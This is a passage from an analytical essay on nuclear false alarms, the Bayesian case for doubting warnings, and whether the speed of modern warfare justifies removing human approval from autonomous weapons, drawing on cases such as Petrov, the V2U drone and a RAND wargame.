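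It is uncertain how close Yeltsin came to a decision. The next day he told reporters that he had used his briefcase for the first time. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, and two colleagues wrote in *Scientific American* in 1997 that the Russian military took about eight minutes to rule out an attack, which left only a few minutes before the deadline to respond. Peter Pry, a former CIA analyst, considered the alarm the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age.

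Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian arms-control negotiator, thought that Western accounts exaggerated the danger. The Cheget briefcase lets the president receive information, talk to commanders and send launch permission to the General Staff, so Yeltsin could have used it without considering an attack. He may also have wanted to look in charge, since his war in Chechnya was going badly. There is no public record of what the three men said. The evidence indicates a serious alert at the top of the Russian government, but it does not support the common claim that Yeltsin was minutes from choosing nuclear war.

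### Vasily Arkhipov

Writers often mention Petrov together with Vasily Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, though Arkhipov's case involved no early-warning alert. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American ships were dropping small explosive charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo, and its crew had no contact with Moscow. According to Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, the exhausted captain thought war might have started and ordered the torpedo made ready. Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine flotilla, helped to calm him, and the submarine surfaced. Other recollections place the critical moment after B-59 surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it and fired warning shots. In both versions, Arkhipov argued against using a weapon that the men with him could have launched, whereas Petrov was assessing a report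 for people elsewhere.

### The five alarms side by side

| Alarm | What appeared | Cause | Time available | Who judged it | What they checked | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 October 1960 | Dozens of missiles | Radar echoes from the moon | About 15 minutes | Slemon, NORAD's deputy commander | Where Khrushchev was | Did not declare an attack |
| 9 November 1979 | 1,400 missiles | Test data in the live system | Minutes for submarine missiles, about 30 for missiles from the Soviet Union | Duty officers at the command posts | Whether satellites and radars showed launches | Launched fighters and a command aircraft, then ended the alert |
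| 3 June 1980 | Changing numbers, from 2 to 2,020 | A faulty chip, sending twos instead of zeros | The same as in 1979 | Duty officers at the command posts | The sensors, the pattern of numbers and one another's displays | Started bomber engines and launched a command aircraft, then ended the alert |
| 26 September 1983 | Five missiles | Sunlight reflected from clouds | About 30 minutes' flight; Petrov took about 5 | Petrov, at the satellite bunker | The number of missiles, the radars and the satellite picture | Reported a false alarm |
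| 25 January 1995 | One missile, apparently from a submarine | A Norwegian research rocket | Roughly 10 to 15 minutes | Radar crew, the General Staff and Yeltsin | Where the rocket was heading | Alerted Yeltsin, tracked the rocket and launched nothing |

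## What the false alarms show about human judgment

None of the five alarms led to a nuclear launch, and many people have concluded from this that human judgment is an effective safeguard. Aspects of History's *Nuclear Near Misses*, a popular account of nine such cases, calls human common sense "the last line of defence" when machines and procedures fail. According to the National Security Archive, Harold Brown told President Carter in 1980 that false warnings were virtually inevitable but that "human safeguards" would keep them from getting out of control.

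Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Machines reported a nuclear attack that was not happening.
2. People disbelieved the report for reasons the machines did not have.
3. An automatic response would have started a nuclear war.
4. Therefore people must stay in the decision to use force.

### What people knew that the machines did not

Most of the machines involved in the false alarms were working, so the alarms were not simply contests between people and machines. In November 1979 and June 1980, officers rejected the false reports largely because the satellites and radars showed nothing, which meant trusting one set of machines over another. In 1995 the Russian radar correctly detected the rocket, and the failure was that nobody had passed Norway's notice of the launch to the radar's crew.

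The alarms of 1960 and 1983 fit the argument better, because in each case a sensor had registered something harmless as missiles. Podvig (2025) writes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that Petrov's crew checked their equipment and software and found no fault. They doubted the alarm because of the satellite's picture and what Petrov knew about the system and how a war was likely to start.

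A programmer could have turned some of these reasons into rules for a computer, such as that five missiles are too few for a real attack, but would have been much less likely to write a rule about where Khrushchev was. Slemon could ask about that because nobody had limited him to a list of approved evidence.

### Why disbelief was reasonable

Even a good warning system will produce mostly false alerts if real attacks are rare enough. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows by how much. The figures that follow are illustrative. Suppose a system gives one false alarm a year, which is a chance of about one in 8,760 in any hour, and detects 90% of real attacks. If P is the chance of an attack in a given hour before any alert, then:

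chance that an alert is real = 0.9P ÷ (0.9P + (1 − P) ÷ 8,760)

Suppose that in quiet times P, the chance of an attack in a given hour, is one in ten million. Over ten million hours, the system would detect 0.9 attacks on average and give about 1,140 false alarms. An alert would therefore have about a 0.08% chance of being real, and an officer who dismissed it would almost certainly be right.

If a crisis raised P to one in a thousand, the same alert from the same equipment would have about an 89% chance of being real. The crisis would have to be extreme, since two weeks at that level would mean nearly a 30% chance of attack.

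A second sensor changes the result again. Suppose it would miss only 5% of real attacks and also gives one false alarm a year, unrelated to the first sensor's.

| | Quiet times | Extreme crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attack in a given hour, before any alert | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| After an alert from the first sensor | 0.08% | 89% |
| If the second sensor then detects nothing | 0.004% | 28% |
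| If the second sensor also reports an attack | 87% | Over 99.9% |

Checking the second sensor takes minutes, and a missile from a nearby submarine may arrive sooner than that. The check may also be inconclusive. A 28% chance of attack is alarming, but launching on an 89% chance would still carry an 11% risk of starting the war by mistake.

The assumed rate of false alarms is about right for serious ones. Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, counts six serious false alarms at NORAD from 1978 to 1980, or two a year. That rate would lower the result for a single alert to 0.04% in quiet times and 80% in the crisis. The probability of an attack, as judged before any alert, affects the result far more and is much harder to estimate. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* points out that such probabilities may rest on so little evidence that they are fuzzy.

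Disbelief was reasonable largely because of when the alarms came. Even in September 1983, a tense month, Petrov did not think the situation made a massive American attack credible. On 28 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban Missile Crisis, officers had much less reason to doubt an attack. Radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported a missile heading from Cuba to Tampa, Florida. According to Aspects of History, the system was running a test tape just as a satellite came over the horizon from the direction of Cuba. Officials were sure the report was mistaken only when no explosion followed.

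American procedure could also have made a crisis more dangerous. Bruce Blair wrote that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and that positive signs from any two were enough for a high-confidence warning. If intelligence already pointed to war, a false alarm from one sensor could therefore have been enough to produce that warning. The procedure would not have required confirmation from a second sensor, the check that does most to expose a false alarm in the example, even though a crisis is when that check is most needed.

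Podvig gives another reason for the good outcomes. Soviet operators knew their warning system was unreliable and tended to treat odd signals as malfunctions. If a more reliable system gave false alarms once a century instead of once a year, a single alert in quiet times would have a 7% chance of being real, and officers would find it much harder to dismiss.

### Whether an automatic response would have started a war

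In 1983 neither side had a machine that launched missiles on any report of an attack. Such a machine would probably have started a war that year, but Soviet procedure was far from automatic. According to Podvig, the Soviet leadership's first step after a confirmed alarm would have been to issue a "preliminary command", which made it physically possible to send a launch order but did not launch any missiles. The General Staff would then normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Even then the leaders could have chosen not to retaliate.

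Petrov's superiors were another safeguard. His report went to the command post of the early-warning army, then to the air-defence forces and then to the General Staff, where false alarms arrived fairly regularly. Podvig finds no evidence that anyone there was preparing to act on this one. He thinks they would probably have recognised it as false without Petrov, and calls the danger "somewhat exaggerated". He also doubts that Yeltsin used his nuclear briefcase during the 1995 alarm. No disinterested source has confirmed that he did, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated the briefcase to him the next day.

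This is a strong objection to the story that one man saved the world, though Podvig concedes that the Soviet record is fragmentary. The objection also depends on a policy that may not last. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has listed reliable data on a missile launch as grounds for using nuclear weapons. Podvig suspects that this provision is partly meant to leave an attacker uncertain and that the old procedures remain.

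A designer could also build caution into a machine by programming it to launch only when both satellites and radars detected an attack. Such a program would not have launched in 1983, because the radars detected nothing. The two illustrative sensors would both give a false alarm in the same hour only about once in 8,800 years, but a program that required both to detect an attack would miss 14.5% of real attacks, compared with 10% for the first sensor alone.

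However, the figure of 8,800 years assumes that the sensors never fail together. If just one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms also appeared on the second, the program would launch by mistake about once in ten years. In November 1979 a simulated attack entered the system after the point where real sensor data came in. A program that took its data from the same place as the officers' screens might well have found that the satellites and radars agreed. The officers avoided this mistake by checking the sensors themselves. The 1995 rocket would have posed a different problem, because it was real and both kinds of sensor could have detected it. The program would also have had to track the rocket and work out where it was going.

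A well-designed program might have handled all five alarms, but only if its designers had foreseen how the evidence could be misleading. People are useful mainly in the cases that designers did not foresee. This supports keeping a person in the decision, but it supports an independent check and a consent rule at least as well. All five alarms happened under a consent rule, meaning that nothing would have been launched unless people acted, so disbelief, hesitation and confusion all had the same safe result. In June 1980 the confusion continued for about half an hour after officers had recognised the false alarm. Under a veto rule, where the launch goes ahead unless someone objects, they would have had to get an objection through during that confusion, before the missiles left.

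### Cases that ended well, and cases that did not

The record of nuclear false alarms contains only cases that ended without a nuclear war, however good or bad the officers' judgment was. This is a selection effect, because if officers had believed a false alarm and launched, there might be nobody left to study the case.

Even without this problem, five alarms would be limited evidence. People with only a 55% chance of judging each alarm correctly would still get all five right about 5% of the time. Five successes make it unlikely that officers were merely guessing, but they can't show that officers are reliable enough for a decision on which millions of lives depend.

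The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is also weaker evidence than it seems. *What Are the Odds?* (Lundgren, 2013) used Bayesian methods to estimate that the expected probability of a nuclear war over the previous 66 years had been more than 50%. This estimate includes deliberate escalation as well as false alarms, and corresponds to a risk of about 1% a year. The chance of 66 years without a nuclear war would be 52% at that rate and 94% at a tenth of it. Because the lower rate makes that outcome less than twice as likely, the outcome is poor evidence for choosing between the two rates.

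Scholars draw opposite conclusions from the same history. Pelopidas, in *Too Close for Comfort*, a Chatham House study of cases in which nuclear weapons were nearly used, concludes from declassified documents and interviews that the world has been lucky. Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, argues that luck played little part because the people in charge of nuclear weapons have nearly always been prudent.

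Tertrais has a good reply to the selection problem, which is that only the mistakes that led to war would be missing from the record. Several people stood between a warning and a launch, so an officer who believed a false alarm would usually have been overruled, and historians would know of the incident as a near miss. If officers often believed false alarms, there should be many such stories. Podvig reports one from the mid-1970s, when a malfunction sent about 30 command centres of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. Staff at all but one recognised the mistake, and that one, a division-level centre, put its unit on alert.

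This is better evidence than Petrov's case, since nobody picked out the 30 centres for having behaved well. Their record is good, but not good enough for a system in which any one of them could start a war. An order to raise readiness is also much less serious than an order to launch.

Air defence does not have this selection problem, because the world survives its mistakes and inquiries record them. People in air defence have clearly erred towards firing, as on the USS Vincennes. Evidence about human judgment under pressure should therefore include Captain Rogers's decision to fire as well as Petrov's decision to report a false alarm.

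People can also disbelieve a warning that is true. Radar operators explained away the Japanese aircraft approaching Pearl Harbor in 1941, and War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* warns that an attacker could exploit this tendency. The attacker could cause a series of false alarms until watch officers were reluctant to declare an emergency, or spread a harmless explanation for a real explosion. An officer who rightly dismisses alerts with a 0.08% chance of being real will also dismiss the rare one that is. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which models an analyst's choice between warning now and waiting to learn more, treats the balance between believing false warnings and disbelieving true ones as the central problem. For nuclear weapons, it is better to err toward disbelief as long as submarines can still retaliate after an attack.

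### Sagan, Perrow and the case that the safeguards worked

Another way to look beyond the good outcomes is to ask what kept each false alarm from escalating. If officers followed a procedure designed for that purpose, the system worked. If they improvised, or something unrelated happened to go right, the next one may not end as well.

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of "normal accidents" after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article on the theory, explains that it applies to systems that are both complex, so that small failures can combine in unexpected ways, and tightly coupled, so that one failure leads to another before anyone can step in. The operators at Three Mile Island could easily have handled any one of the four failures by itself. Together the failures produced misleading readings, and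 the operators made matters worse by following their training. Someone who arrived about two hours later, with a fresh eye, saw what was wrong. Perrow calls such accidents normal, though they are rare, because they are impossible to design out.

The rival view, high reliability theory, holds that organisations can run dangerous systems safely if they work hard enough at it. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the requirements, including backup channels that are independent of one another, authority for the people closest to a problem to act on it, constant training, and learning from near misses.

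The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). This should have been an easy case for high reliability theory, because the military had money, discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accident, but Sagan found a long list of near misses. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field, an air base in Wisconsin, a fault triggered the wrong alarm, the one that ordered nuclear-armed fighters to launch. The pilots believed that war was starting. The base commander telephoned Duluth, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop the aircraft.

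No procedure provided for a car on the runway, so Sagan regards such cases as evidence against the system. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* (Milan, 2016) quotes Sagan's closing judgment that the military had "less success than we knew" but "more success than we should have reasonably expected".

Sagan also argued that safety devices and backups can cause accidents. The false alarms support this. The simulated attack of 1979 came from a test of new computers, and the false numbers of 1980 came from messages sent to check that the lines worked. Podvig describes a Soviet example from January 1978, when the commander of a radar site in the Far East demonstrated the system to a visiting party official without telling headquarters. The training data showed a Chinese missile attack, which reached the General Staff as a real alarm. The early-warning army's command post cancelled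 the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact.

But planned safeguards also succeeded in this history. In November 1979, a conference of duty officers ruled out an attack after six minutes, whereas preparing a counter-strike against a submarine-launched attack took ten. The precautions adopted afterward also worked when test data entered the system again in March 1980. Perrow himself used the American warning system as an example of independent backups that give operators plenty of information, according to a summary by Dan Bricklin that *Normal Accident Theory* (iang, 2004) reproduces.

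Sagan's case is strongest for crises, when forces are on alert and unusual events come close together. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, drawing partly on his book, warns that a country that raises its alert while checking a false alarm may lead its opponent to do the same, and the opponent's preparations then look like confirmation. Extra sensors cannot remove this danger, and none of the five alarms tested it.

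Perrow also argued that fast, tightly coupled systems seem to need control from the top, while confusing failures need people near the problem who are free to interpret them, and that it is hard to have both. Nuclear forces can partly avoid this conflict by letting junior officers doubt a warning, which is fairly safe, without giving them the power to launch, which is dangerous, as the men aboard the submarine B-59 found.

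### What a missile-defence crew has in common with Petrov

The officers who judged the five alarms correctly mostly had time to check them, a source of evidence independent of the alarm, little expectation of an attack, and freedom to wait. A missile-defence crew usually has some of these advantages, but seldom all four.

American warning satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' notice of Soviet land-based missiles, according to the National Security Archive. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had about a minute, and a destroyer facing a fast sea-skimming missile may have 15 seconds.

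Independent evidence often exists but doesn't reach the crew. An E-3 correctly identified the F/A-18 near Karbala, and Captain Carlson correctly identified the Iranian airliner, but neither identification reached the crews that fired. Armed forces can improve this with better links and procedures, which makes it the most promising of the four to work on.

Crews generally expect to be attacked, but they should ask how likely the particular attack on the screen is. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had good reason to expect ballistic missiles. They had much less reason to expect an anti-radiation missile, which normally comes from an aircraft, because no Iraqi aircraft were flying and thousands of friendly ones were. By Bayes' rule, they had reason to doubt the alarm, but their training had not taught them to think this way.

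The greatest difference is that a country with submarines at sea can leave a doubtful warning unanswered and still retaliate later if it turns out to be true, while a crew that waits too long to shoot at a real missile loses its only chance to stop it and may be killed. A mistaken shot also does far less harm than a mistaken nuclear launch, though it can still kill 290 people. Petrov's restraint is therefore a poor model for a ship with a missile seconds away. It is a much better one for a crew watching a slow, unidentified aircraft, or for analysts working through a list of suspects, who can put a doubtful name aside until the next day.

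## The argument that speed forces humans out

If waiting can be fatal for one ship, a fast enough enemy might make human approval unaffordable for a whole armed force. This is the main argument for taking people out of decisions to use force. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The side that decides faster wins.
2. A person's decision is the slowest step, and machines can't speed it up much.
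3. At least one rival will remove that step.
4. A force that keeps it will lose to that rival.
5. Therefore a force that wants to win must remove it too.

### Who makes the argument

At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in 2020, Senator Gary Peters mentioned Poseidon, a nuclear-capable Russian underwater weapon that steers itself, and asked whether the United States would be at a disadvantage if it required human involvement and its adversaries did not. In reply, General Terrence O'Shaughnessy called for a human on the loop so that the military could operate at "the speed of relevance". He complained that in some systems "the human is the loop". But he expected some decisions to stay with people for ethical and moral reasons, though he did not say which.

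Poseidon is an odd example because it would probably need a day or more to cross an ocean, so a person who could communicate with it would have plenty of time to decide. It has to steer itself mainly because radio signals hardly penetrate seawater.

At a symposium in February 2024, Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and artificial intelligence officer, asked whether there would always be a human in the loop for every autonomous decision, and answered, "I don't think that's possible anymore" (The Washington Times, 2024). His claim is about feasibility, and it covers many decisions unrelated to firing a weapon. Martell also said that whoever deploys a technology would always understand its limits and take responsibility for it. That would leave control with the commander, even where the operator no longer approves each action.

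The fullest version of this argument is in an opinion essay that The Cipher Brief published in 2026. The essayist argues that as long as a person handles the "decide" step of the OODA loop, the whole cycle runs at human speed, however fast software observes and orients, and that an adversary willing to leave the person out would be faster by orders of magnitude. The essayist limits the argument to situations where the difference in speed between attack and defence determines the outcome, and wants people to keep making most other decisions.

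The essay's evidence comes from computer security. The Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker, measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that uses it. That average fell below a year in about 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker projects one minute by 2028. AI tools can now both find a flaw and write a repair, but they usually send the repair to a person for review, and the essayist thinks that in some operations waiting for this review will mean losing.

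That is a strong case for letting software block an attack or install an urgent repair by itself. It doesn't carry over easily to missiles and bombs, as the essayist partly accepts. A defender can usually reverse a bad repair, and a mistake generally breaks a network rather than killing a crew.

### Whether the faster decision wins

In missile defence the first two premises are often true, because a crew that has 15 seconds to decide can lose the ship by taking 20.

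Most other uses of force leave more time. In a 2020 article for Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation, Fukuda divides military AI into systems that must decide at machine speed and systems that decide slowly enough to work with people. The fast group includes missile defence, cyber defence and the systems that protect tanks from rockets, while the slow group includes loitering munitions, decoys, large drone swarms and software that advises commanders. Fukuda expects the slower systems to become the most common on future battlefields, yet he writes that the side with the faster decision cycle will have an overwhelming advantage. If most systems leave time for a person, that advantage should be much smaller outside the fast group.

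Speed matters more against a mobile rocket launcher, which may move during a ten-minute check, than against a bridge, an airfield or an ammunition depot. Even for mobile targets, human approval is often a small part of the delay. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* describes Glaz/Groza, Russian software that turns drone video into targeting data and links drone operators directly to artillery and other firing units. It cut the time from detecting a target to hitting it from hours to minutes by improving communication between people, and drone operators remained part of the process.

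The Cipher Brief essayist is right that human approval becomes a larger share of the delay as everything else gets faster. Suppose an attack takes two hours from detection to impact, including five minutes for a person to approve it. Removing the approval would save about 4% of the time. If software cut the other steps to ten minutes in total, the same approval would take up a third of the new total. But those five minutes matter only if the target can escape or do damage during them.

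A reviewer can often quickly check something the machine did not consider, as Slemon did by asking where Khrushchev was. A targeting officer wouldn't need to repeat hours of image analysis to ask whether any friendly unit had reported being in the area. Such checks count against the essayist's further argument that there is little point in having a reviewer who doesn't repeat the machine's work, and little point in using the machine if the reviewer does.

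### Whether rivals have removed people

The best evidence for the third premise is Russia's V2U, a loitering munition that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, selects its own targets and carries an Nvidia computing module. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that it first appeared in combat in Ukraine's Sumy region in February 2025. By mid-May the Ukrainian drone specialist Serhii Beskrestnov estimated that Russia was using as many as 30 to 50 a day.

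These early V2Us also had a mobile-phone modem that let an operator fly them by hand. In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (April 2026), the think tank CSIS reports that drones recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem or other external communication system. CSIS concludes that Russia has likely used a fully autonomous weapon in combat.

The missing modem is good evidence that nobody could stop those drones after launch. It doesn't by itself show how they chose their targets, since a drone without a modem could also fly to a place that someone had selected beforehand. The recovered computer and image-recognition software make it more likely that the drones selected their own targets.

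The most striking report of V2U drones selecting their own targets is inconclusive. In May 2025, seven V2Us attacked near a parcel depot and a market in the village of Velykyi Burluk. Beskrestnov said the drones had apparently detected vehicles and people there, formed a circle and then dived. But V2Us recovered the following month still had modems, so an operator may have directed some or all of the attack. If the drones did select the targets themselves, either they could not distinguish civilian vehicles from military ones or their programmers had set them to attack both.

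The V2U isn't evidence that Russia removed people to gain speed, even on the least favourable reading. The advantage CSIS describes is that a drone without a radio link has no link to jam. The V2U is propeller-driven and has a range of tens of kilometres, so an operator with a working link would have had time to look at the target.

Other Russian drones leave more to a human. An operator chooses the target for the Molniya, a cheap drone made largely of foam and plywood, and the drone uses machine vision to follow that target after losing its signal. CSIS cites a report of about 2,200 launches of one version, the Molniya-2, in September 2025. The Lancet, a more expensive loitering munition, also has software that can guide it in its final approach. Ukrainian specialists studied video of one strike that seemed to show the software steering, but thought a person had probably been in control.

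Ukraine has moved in the same direction, again for reasons other than speed. The Cipher Brief's article on the Ukrainian front reports that one brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a week and that many frontline units have only 50–60% of their authorised troops. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wants to move operators off the battlefield, first by letting them fly drones from anywhere in the country and eventually by making the drones fully autonomous. Flying remotely protects the operators and still relies on their judgment. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that Ukraine's AI-equipped systems typically do not find, select and attack targets entirely by themselves.

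Just Security knows of no reports that the United States has deployed fully autonomous weapons for attack, though the Pentagon has not directly denied it. Just Security says Project Whiplash, an effort to build armed autonomous jet skis, might eventually produce such a weapon.

The third premise is therefore partly true of one weapon and mostly a forecast about the rest. The forecast could still come true because people believe it. Switching from a consent rule to a veto rule may only require changing software settings, so rivals can't easily verify that the other side still requires approval. A Russian or Chinese officer who wanted to remove human approval could quote O'Shaughnessy's testimony as evidence that the Americans were about to do so.

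### Buying time

The fourth premise is that a force can't change how much time it has. But at the same hearing, O'Shaughnessy asked for radars that would give defenders more time. When Senator Angus King asked whether the United States had adequate sensors to detect something coming over the Arctic, O'Shaughnessy said it did not and called for over-the-horizon radars, which bounce radio waves off the upper atmosphere to see far beyond the curve of the Earth. Each extra 1,000 km of detection range gives defenders about 67 more minutes against a cruise missile flying at 900 km/h, and about ten more minutes against a hypersonic missile flying at 1,700 m/s.

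O'Shaughnessy also wanted fighters that could fly far enough to shoot down bombers before they launched their missiles. One decision about a bomber could then replace several rushed decisions about missiles. A person would have more time to decide but less evidence of what the enemy intends. A bomber that hasn't fired may be on a routine patrol, and O'Shaughnessy noted that Russian bombers were approaching more often.

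A force can also limit the damage from a late decision. This makes waiting for approval a risk the force can survive, although it gives the radar crew no more time. A salvo that gets through may destroy all 40 aircraft parked at one airfield, but only eight if the air force disperses them among five. Hardening also helps, since an aircraft in a concrete shelter may survive a near miss that would wreck it in the open. Missiles on submarines are the extreme case, because they free a president from the deadline that launch on warning creates.

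These measures cost money, and better AI could weaken some of them. Dispersing a force, for example, protects it only while the enemy can't find most of it. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports that experts convened by the research organisation RAND worried that faster analysis of sensor data and public information could convince countries that their nuclear forces were becoming vulnerable.

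Admiral Charles Richard, then head of Strategic Command, gave the committee another answer. He testified that the United States was defending itself against Russian and Chinese hypersonic weapons "by deterrence", threatening retaliation that neither country would accept. Such retaliation doesn't depend on anyone reacting in seconds. King replied that he didn't understand how deterrence would work once a hypersonic missile had taken out an aircraft carrier, and Richard said he would need a classified session to explain. King had a point, because a carrier can't be dispersed and its crew still need a defence that works in time. Automatic defence may well be necessary for such a ship, but who should decide what to attack in return is a separate question.

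### When two fast systems react to each other

Even a force that gains from removing human approval may be worse off if its enemy does the same. CNAS (2021) reports that Chinese and American scholars share a fear that combat could outpace people's ability to control it. Some Chinese writers call this point a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans call it "hyperwar". CNAS warns that people might then lose control over escalation and find it much harder to end a war.

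The mechanism doesn't require either machine to malfunction. Imagine two fleets close together in a crisis, each operating its weapons under a veto rule:

1. One fleet's surveillance drone strays toward the other's ships.
2. The ships' computer classifies the drone as an attacker and fires at it.
3. The first fleet's computer detects the launch, can't tell what the missile is aimed at, and fires at the ship that launched it.
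4. The second fleet's computer now detects a real attack and answers with more missiles.

Nobody in either fleet has decided to start a battle, but each computer has followed its rules, and each shot triggers return fire from the other side's computer.

Whether the exchange grows depends on how many further shots each shot provokes on average. If the average is 0.5, one mistaken shot leads to about one more and the exchange dies out. If it is 1.5, five rounds of replies bring the total to about 21 shots. The speed of the exchange determines how many rounds pass before anyone can stop it. Suppose the commanders need five minutes to understand what is happening and order a halt. If a round takes one minute, five rounds will have passed by then, but if a round takes ten minutes, they can stop the first reply.

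Requiring human approval slows an exchange of fire. It may also reduce the number of replies, because a person can choose not to return fire. But an angry or frightened crew might respond to a provocation that a cautiously designed program would ignore.

The usual comparison is with the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, and writers call the military version a "flash war". According to US regulators, a program was selling 75,000 US share-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It set its pace at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. Other buyers withdrew. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points, but it recovered much of the loss within minutes. The recovery began after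 the futures exchange's computers automatically stopped trading for five seconds.

The two cases share a feedback loop in which ordinary rules produce a result that nobody chose. But the exchanges could halt all the traders at once, and they later cancelled thousands of the most abnormal trades. No one has the authority to pause two hostile fleets, and no one can reverse the sinking of a ship. War is also slower than trading, because missiles take time to arrive, launchers run out of ammunition, and ships have to be within range of each other. A flash war is therefore most plausible where forces are already close together and have allowed their machines to fire at the other side's ships and aircraft. Systems that can attack only incoming missiles are much less likely to start one.

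### RAND's wargame

RAND's 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* describes a wargame about a future crisis in East Asia in which China, the United States and American allies such as Japan all had large numbers of autonomous systems. In the game, China left many battlefield decisions to AI but still had many people aboard its ships and submarines. The United States and Japan mostly kept the decisions with people and sent machines into danger.

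According to Fukuda's account for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, the American and Japanese players first set their ships' missile defences to full autonomy during an exercise, and China only watched. China then followed its AI's advice and blockaded one Japanese port with one destroyer, which baffled the American players. When this failed, Chinese forces tried to stop Japanese civilian ships from leaving port and sank an uncrewed cargo ship. They also shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting their submarines. The American and Japanese players judged this unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China answered with a full-scale missile attack, the allied fleets withdrew, and China declared victory.

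RAND reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in its wargame. It also found that players changed their systems' level of autonomy to signal resolve. It expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis.

In Fukuda's sequence, misunderstanding plays a larger part than speed. The Americans could not tell what the one-ship blockade meant, and China may have thought that sinking uncrewed vessels was a low-risk step. None of the moves he describes is a rapid exchange of fire between two machines, and people made the decision that caused the first deaths.

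The game gives the speed argument some support, since the side that relied more on human decisions lost the initiative and withdrew. But China gained the initiative mainly because it was willing to escalate, and Fukuda doesn't describe it deciding faster than the other side. He also points out that the result of a single game depends heavily on its players. Different players might have ignored the blockade or accepted the loss of the uncrewed aircraft.

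### Which decisions the argument reaches

Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger, argues for keeping people in decisions where the evidence is hardest to read. *We Shot the Wrong People*, an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, describes a firefight in the Afghan mountains in August 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. Snipers and a machine-gun team reported movement, and Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

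This could be an argument for replacing the platoon leader, and Ramos accepts that software might have helped by pointing out contradictions between the reports. The essay argues for human judgment because ground combat is full of things that a sensor can detect but not explain. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Soldiers have to infer which from the context, and Ramos doubts that more data or computing power will let a machine do this. The people on the ridge got it wrong in 2009, so the incident can't establish that people do this better, but it does show that the mistake came from how the evidence fitted together and that a faster decision would not have corrected it.

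Ramos concedes that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in well-organised airspace. Missiles can also leave people very little time to decide in these places. Ramos perhaps concedes too much, given the shootdown of the Tornado over Kuwait.

| Decision | Does speed justify removing a person's approval? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shooting down an incoming missile | Often | Approval may take longer than the whole decision window |
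| Blocking a cyberattack | Often, if the defender can undo the action | Attackers may exploit a flaw within a day of its disclosure |
| Shooting down slow drones | Mainly in a saturation attack | One drone may leave time to look, but a hundred may not |
| Attacking a target behind enemy jamming | No | The obstacle is a broken link, and the target may be slow or stationary |
| Firing at a ship or aircraft that may have a crew | Rarely | A mistake can kill many people and start an exchange of fire |
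| Striking a fixed target or a person on a list | No | Waiting seldom costs more than a delayed strike |
| Launching nuclear weapons | No, if enough of them can survive an attack | A leader can wait and still retaliate |

The boundary between the first row and the fifth is the hardest to maintain, because a crew can't always tell which of the two decisions it is making. A rule that lets a computer fire at missiles without approval is safe only to the extent that the computer can recognise them correctly.

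## Limits set in advance and the rules governments have adopted

If a computer may fire before anyone can look at the target, people have to decide earlier. They can choose what the weapon may fire at, where, for how long and how many times. Governments disagree about whether deciding that early gives people enough control. Most of the rules they have adopted so far are national policies that a later government can change.

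### What people can fix beforehand

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, has since 2021 urged states to limit the types of target that autonomous weapons may attack and the area, duration and scale of their use. Each limit guards against a different mistake.

A limit on target type protects anything the weapon's sensors can distinguish from the target, so it works best when few harmless things look like the target to those sensors. The Patriot criteria that the Tornado met were a very loose limit of this kind.

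Limits on area and duration keep the weapon within conditions the commander knows about. A commander who finds no fishing boats in a stretch of sea at noon can be fairly confident that there are still none at 12:10, but not at 6 p.m.

A cap on the number of shots does not prevent the first mistake, but it stops the weapon from repeating it indefinitely, which CNAS feared a fully autonomous Patriot might do. However, a large salvo may use up the cap while missiles are still arriving.

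Rules for switching modes specify who may turn on automatic fire and what that person must check first. In 2003 the operator who ordered Patriot units to "operate" apparently didn't expect them to fire at a track already on the screen. A rule could require the operator to review every track the weapon would immediately attack before switching modes, and the display could list those tracks.

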